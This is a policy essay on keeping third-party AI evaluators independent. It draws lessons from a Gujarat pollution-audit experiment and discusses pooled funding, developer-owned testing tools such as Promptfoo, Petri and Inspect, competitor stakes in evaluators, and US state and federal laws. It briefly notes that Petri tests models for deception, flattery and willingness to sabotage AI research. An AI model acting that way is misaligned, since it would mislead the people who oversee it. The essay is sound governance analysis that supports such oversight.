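Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, they reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the repeat checks found 59% over. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. A switch to better auditors can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory hadn't hired them.

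Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. Because the cuts were concentrated there, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The size of the fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

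Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others to work. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency, even if a fund paid their fees. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the flat fee and also take a secret payment.

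Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. A government that copied only the central fund would have little reason to expect an 80% cut in false reports.

Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's behaviour, because a second team can repeat the measurements and expect similar results. More importantly, the factories didn't supply the measuring equipment. If they had supplied equipment that read too low, the auditors and the people checking them would have got the same wrong figure. Random assignment would likewise fail to expose a bias in Promptfoo if both the evaluator and the checker used it.

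### How a pooled fund for AI would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI, but with money from the companies. Their proposal relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside evaluators licensed to check AI systems against set requirements. The Gujarat experiment didn't test an industry levy, because the researchers raised the pool themselves.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model that an IVO must by law assess. The developer pays a compulsory fee in advance, based on how complex the assessment will be. Publicly traded American companies already pay similar fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors.

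One public or non-profit body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kind of work. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees and runs a committee that assigns the evaluator. Interested IVOs submit plans that set out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. The committee rejects technically weak plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them. The developer may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it can't pick a replacement.

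If the developer then refuses to hand over its monitoring logs, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision on whether it must. If the logs still don't arrive, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer can't obtain a passing result by withholding information.

The developer can fix any problem the IVO finds, and the IVO then tests the fix. If the developer disputes a finding, the administrator chooses another IVO, or a group of them, to review it. A protected reserve pays for the review, and neither the companies nor the first IVO can veto it. Any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record.

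The administrator pays the IVO for completing stages of the work. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and the administrator doesn't need to see the findings.

Checking is probably the weakest part of this plan compared with the Gujarat experiment. The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, but Kalkar and colleagues set no minimum share. They also suggest including simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work to test their skill. These cases could serve the same purpose for AI as the repeat readings did in Gujarat, because the people who set up a simulated case know which faults the evaluator should find.

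The plan deals with tools only indirectly. A standards body would approve testing methods, and IVOs would have to show that their methods suit the question being tested. Companies that supply testing infrastructure could comment on a request for bids but not vote on who wins. An IVO could still propose to test an OpenAI model with Promptfoo, and the committee would have to notice the conflict and object.

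### Cost, expertise and capture of the fund

The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and it didn't cover the repeat checks. An honest AI evaluation would probably cost more than a lenient one too, but large developers could afford it. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months. Suppose each release needed 24 person-months of work, as Apollo Research's project at OpenAI did, and an evaluator cost $300,000 a year. Six assessments a year would then cost $3.6 million in staff. That is 0.7% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois's new audit law applies.

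The fee would be harder on a small company, such as one that sells a tutoring program built on someone else's model. If the company had $2 million in annual revenue, a $100,000 fee would take 5% of it. A sliding scale would help, but larger companies would then have to pay the difference.

Recruiting enough evaluators would be harder than funding them. Five developers with six releases each would need 30 assessments a year, which would take 60 full-time evaluators at Apollo's level of effort. Qualified evaluators are already scarce. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that IVOs assess high-risk uses of AI in places such as schools, which would require many more people with other expertise.

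A shortage of evaluators also weakens the separation. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. But if only six IVOs could test a model for biological risks, and three of them had conflicts of interest and two were busy, the developer would know in advance which one it would get. The fund could pay to train new evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues set aside part of the budget for that, but training them would take years.

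A pooled fund also creates a new target for influence. An evaluator that annoys one developer can still work for others, but one that annoyed the fund's administrator could lose nearly all its work. Developers could lobby over who sits on the committee, which methods count as valid and how large the fees are. If the fund's budget were too small, its evaluations would be shallow even if its staff were honest. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules, yearly financial audits and a public body that approves the budget. These measures would make capture harder, but developers would still have a strong interest in every decision about the fund's committee, methods and budget.

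A voluntary fund is weak because it depends on the funder continuing to contribute. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts, is an example. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't cut off a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time.

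Most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet. A compulsory fund would require legislation, and Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a voluntary arrangement.

### A ban on developer-owned tools

A government could let OpenAI keep Promptfoo but refuse to accept Promptfoo's results as official findings about AI models. Banks could still use Promptfoo to find leaks in their own assistants. The Federal Reserve would similarly have let Security Pacific own a rating agency that issued no public ratings.

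Such a ban would be simple to apply to the harness but not to the grader, because the developers being tested also make the best models for grading answers. Banning every developer's model would leave evaluators with weaker graders, or with human graders, who are slow and expensive. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring an evaluator that uses a grader from the company under test to add a second grader from an unrelated developer.

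The ban could also deprive evaluators of the best tool. Suppose Promptfoo finds 80% of the faults in a typical assistant and the best tool independent of AI developers finds 60%. Evaluators who had to give up Promptfoo would miss twice as many faults. They could keep most of the benefit by using Promptfoo to look for faults and confirming each one by other means, since a fault that an evaluator can reproduce is real whichever tool found it. Confirmation cannot reveal faults that Promptfoo never reported, so the ban is most useful for favourable findings.

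### Anthropic's transfer of Petri

Two months after OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, Anthropic gave up ownership of Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for tendencies such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. One model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

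Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. IT Brief New Zealand reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was giving up direct control of the tool. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. With that explanation, Anthropic came close to admitting that a developer's ownership can damage a tool's credibility, even when the code is public.

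Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian but didn't say in its announcement who would pay for Meridian's work on the tool, who would approve changes to it, or whether Anthropic had kept any rights over it. The tool's independence depends on these details. If Anthropic were Meridian's main donor, for example, Meridian might hesitate to add a scenario that Claude handled badly.

The transfer would be more convincing if it came with several years of funding from more than one source, and if Meridian publicly explained every change to the default scenarios or scoring instructions. Anthropic could also promise not to seek a seat on Meridian's board.

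Even on those terms, Anthropic would keep some influence after the transfer. Anthropic's fellowship programme developed Petri, so the tool probably still reflects that group's view of which behaviour is worrying. Anthropic also has long experience of running its models through Petri, which could help Claude do well on it. New scenarios from outside Anthropic would gradually reduce both advantages.

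### Inspect and other public tools

A government can also build the tool itself. UK AISI released Inspect, an evaluation harness, as open-source software in May 2024. The user supplies a set of tasks, a method for getting answers from the model and a scorer, and Inspect runs the test and keeps detailed logs. Users can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others by changing a single setting.

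Outside evaluators have widely adopted Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

AISI sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to raise one company's score. It could still come under political pressure, for instance if ministers were seeking investment from an AI developer. The tool's open licence limits that danger, since METR or anyone else could copy the tool and continue developing it.

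Because Inspect is popular, a mistake in its code could affect several evaluators' results at once. If AISI, METR and Apollo all test a model with it, readers might take their agreement as confirmation even if it came from a shared error. Public ownership of Inspect also doesn't determine which grader is used, since an evaluator can run it with OpenAI's model as the judge.

Public tools need steady money, too. AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the American government's AI testing centre all use Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers asked for $50,000 in a Manifund funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, to keep the collection going while they looked for longer-term support. By comparison, Promptfoo had raised about $23 million from investors before OpenAI bought it. If governments want evaluators to use neutral tools, paying for maintaining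 those tools would be one of the cheapest ways to help.

Inspect and Petri are also becoming linked through Meridian Labs. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder of Meridian Labs, and Anthropic says Petri has joined a set of tools there that includes Inspect. But UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, still lists AISI as the author. A small group of people therefore has a lot of influence over the tools that outside evaluators use, and evaluators should know who funds that group even if no developer owns it.

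### Evaluators with a rival's money

Ending one developer's ownership of a tool does little good if another developer owns the evaluator that uses it. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models without breaking that condition.

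Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment because of the stake. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor usually has little. But Anthropic would gain if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI might worry about what Goodfire's staff learn from its systems.

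AEF-1 could close this gap by extending its ban on control to the tested company's direct competitors. OSHA did something similar when it stopped a testing laboratory from certifying products that competed with those made by its owner's other companies. Banning even small investments by competitors would go too far, because few groups can do Goodfire's kind of work. Capping competitors' stakes at a few percent, and requiring disclosure of smaller ones, would prevent the stakes most likely to bring influence.

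Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in AEF-1's question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks but could still correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

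### What American laws cover

American lawmakers have started to regulate outside evaluators, but they have paid much more attention to the evaluators than to their tools:

| Measure | Must developers get an assessment? | Evaluator's independence | Funding | Tools and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditor must be financially independent | Developer hires the auditor | No rule identified |
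| California SB 813 (law) | No | No operational or management dependence on the company assessed | Company assessed may pay, but not according to the result | Evaluators must list them when they apply |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No | Independence standards for auditors on a state register | No rule identified | No rule identified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | No | State approves up to five evaluators | No rule identified | State sets the risk standards |
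| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department licenses evaluators | No rule identified | Federal testing centre would develop frameworks and standards |

None of these measures appears to create a pooled fund or to forbid a developer to own the tools that an evaluator uses.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring an assessment. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The rule covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would therefore be less than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue in the previous year.

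The law lets the developer choose its auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor must be financially independent of frontier companies, but an auditor that depends on their fees probably can't be fully independent. A compliance audit also differs from a test of the model. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without checking whether the developer's grader was too lenient.

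California's SB 813 is the most detailed on independence. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates. The company can pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but the company can still take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome report, as the factories could.

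SB 813 also comes closest to regulating tools. An evaluator applying to become an IVO must list the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, so one planning to test OpenAI's models with Promptfoo would have to disclose that. The agency could treat this as operational dependence on an OpenAI affiliate. The case for doing so would be strong if the attacks came from Promptfoo's servers, which OpenAI could switch off, and weak if the evaluator ran a copy of the code on its own machines. The agency could settle this in its criteria by asking applicants who owns each tool and what they would do if the owner withdrew it.

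California does not require anyone to hire an IVO, so a developer that dislikes the criteria can ignore them. The companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more broadly and requires them to register with the state by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary, but Kalkar and colleagues report that a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That gives companies a reason to take part. If the state lets them choose among the five evaluators, it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient one. Connecticut lawmakers could prevent this by having the state assign the evaluator, which would cost almost nothing in a pilot of this size.

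The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine compulsory assessments with federal licences. It would also ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The centre could use these to require evaluators to disclose who owns their tools and to check those tools for bias. If the standards did not cover ownership, a licensed evaluator might meet them all and still test OpenAI's models with OpenAI's software.
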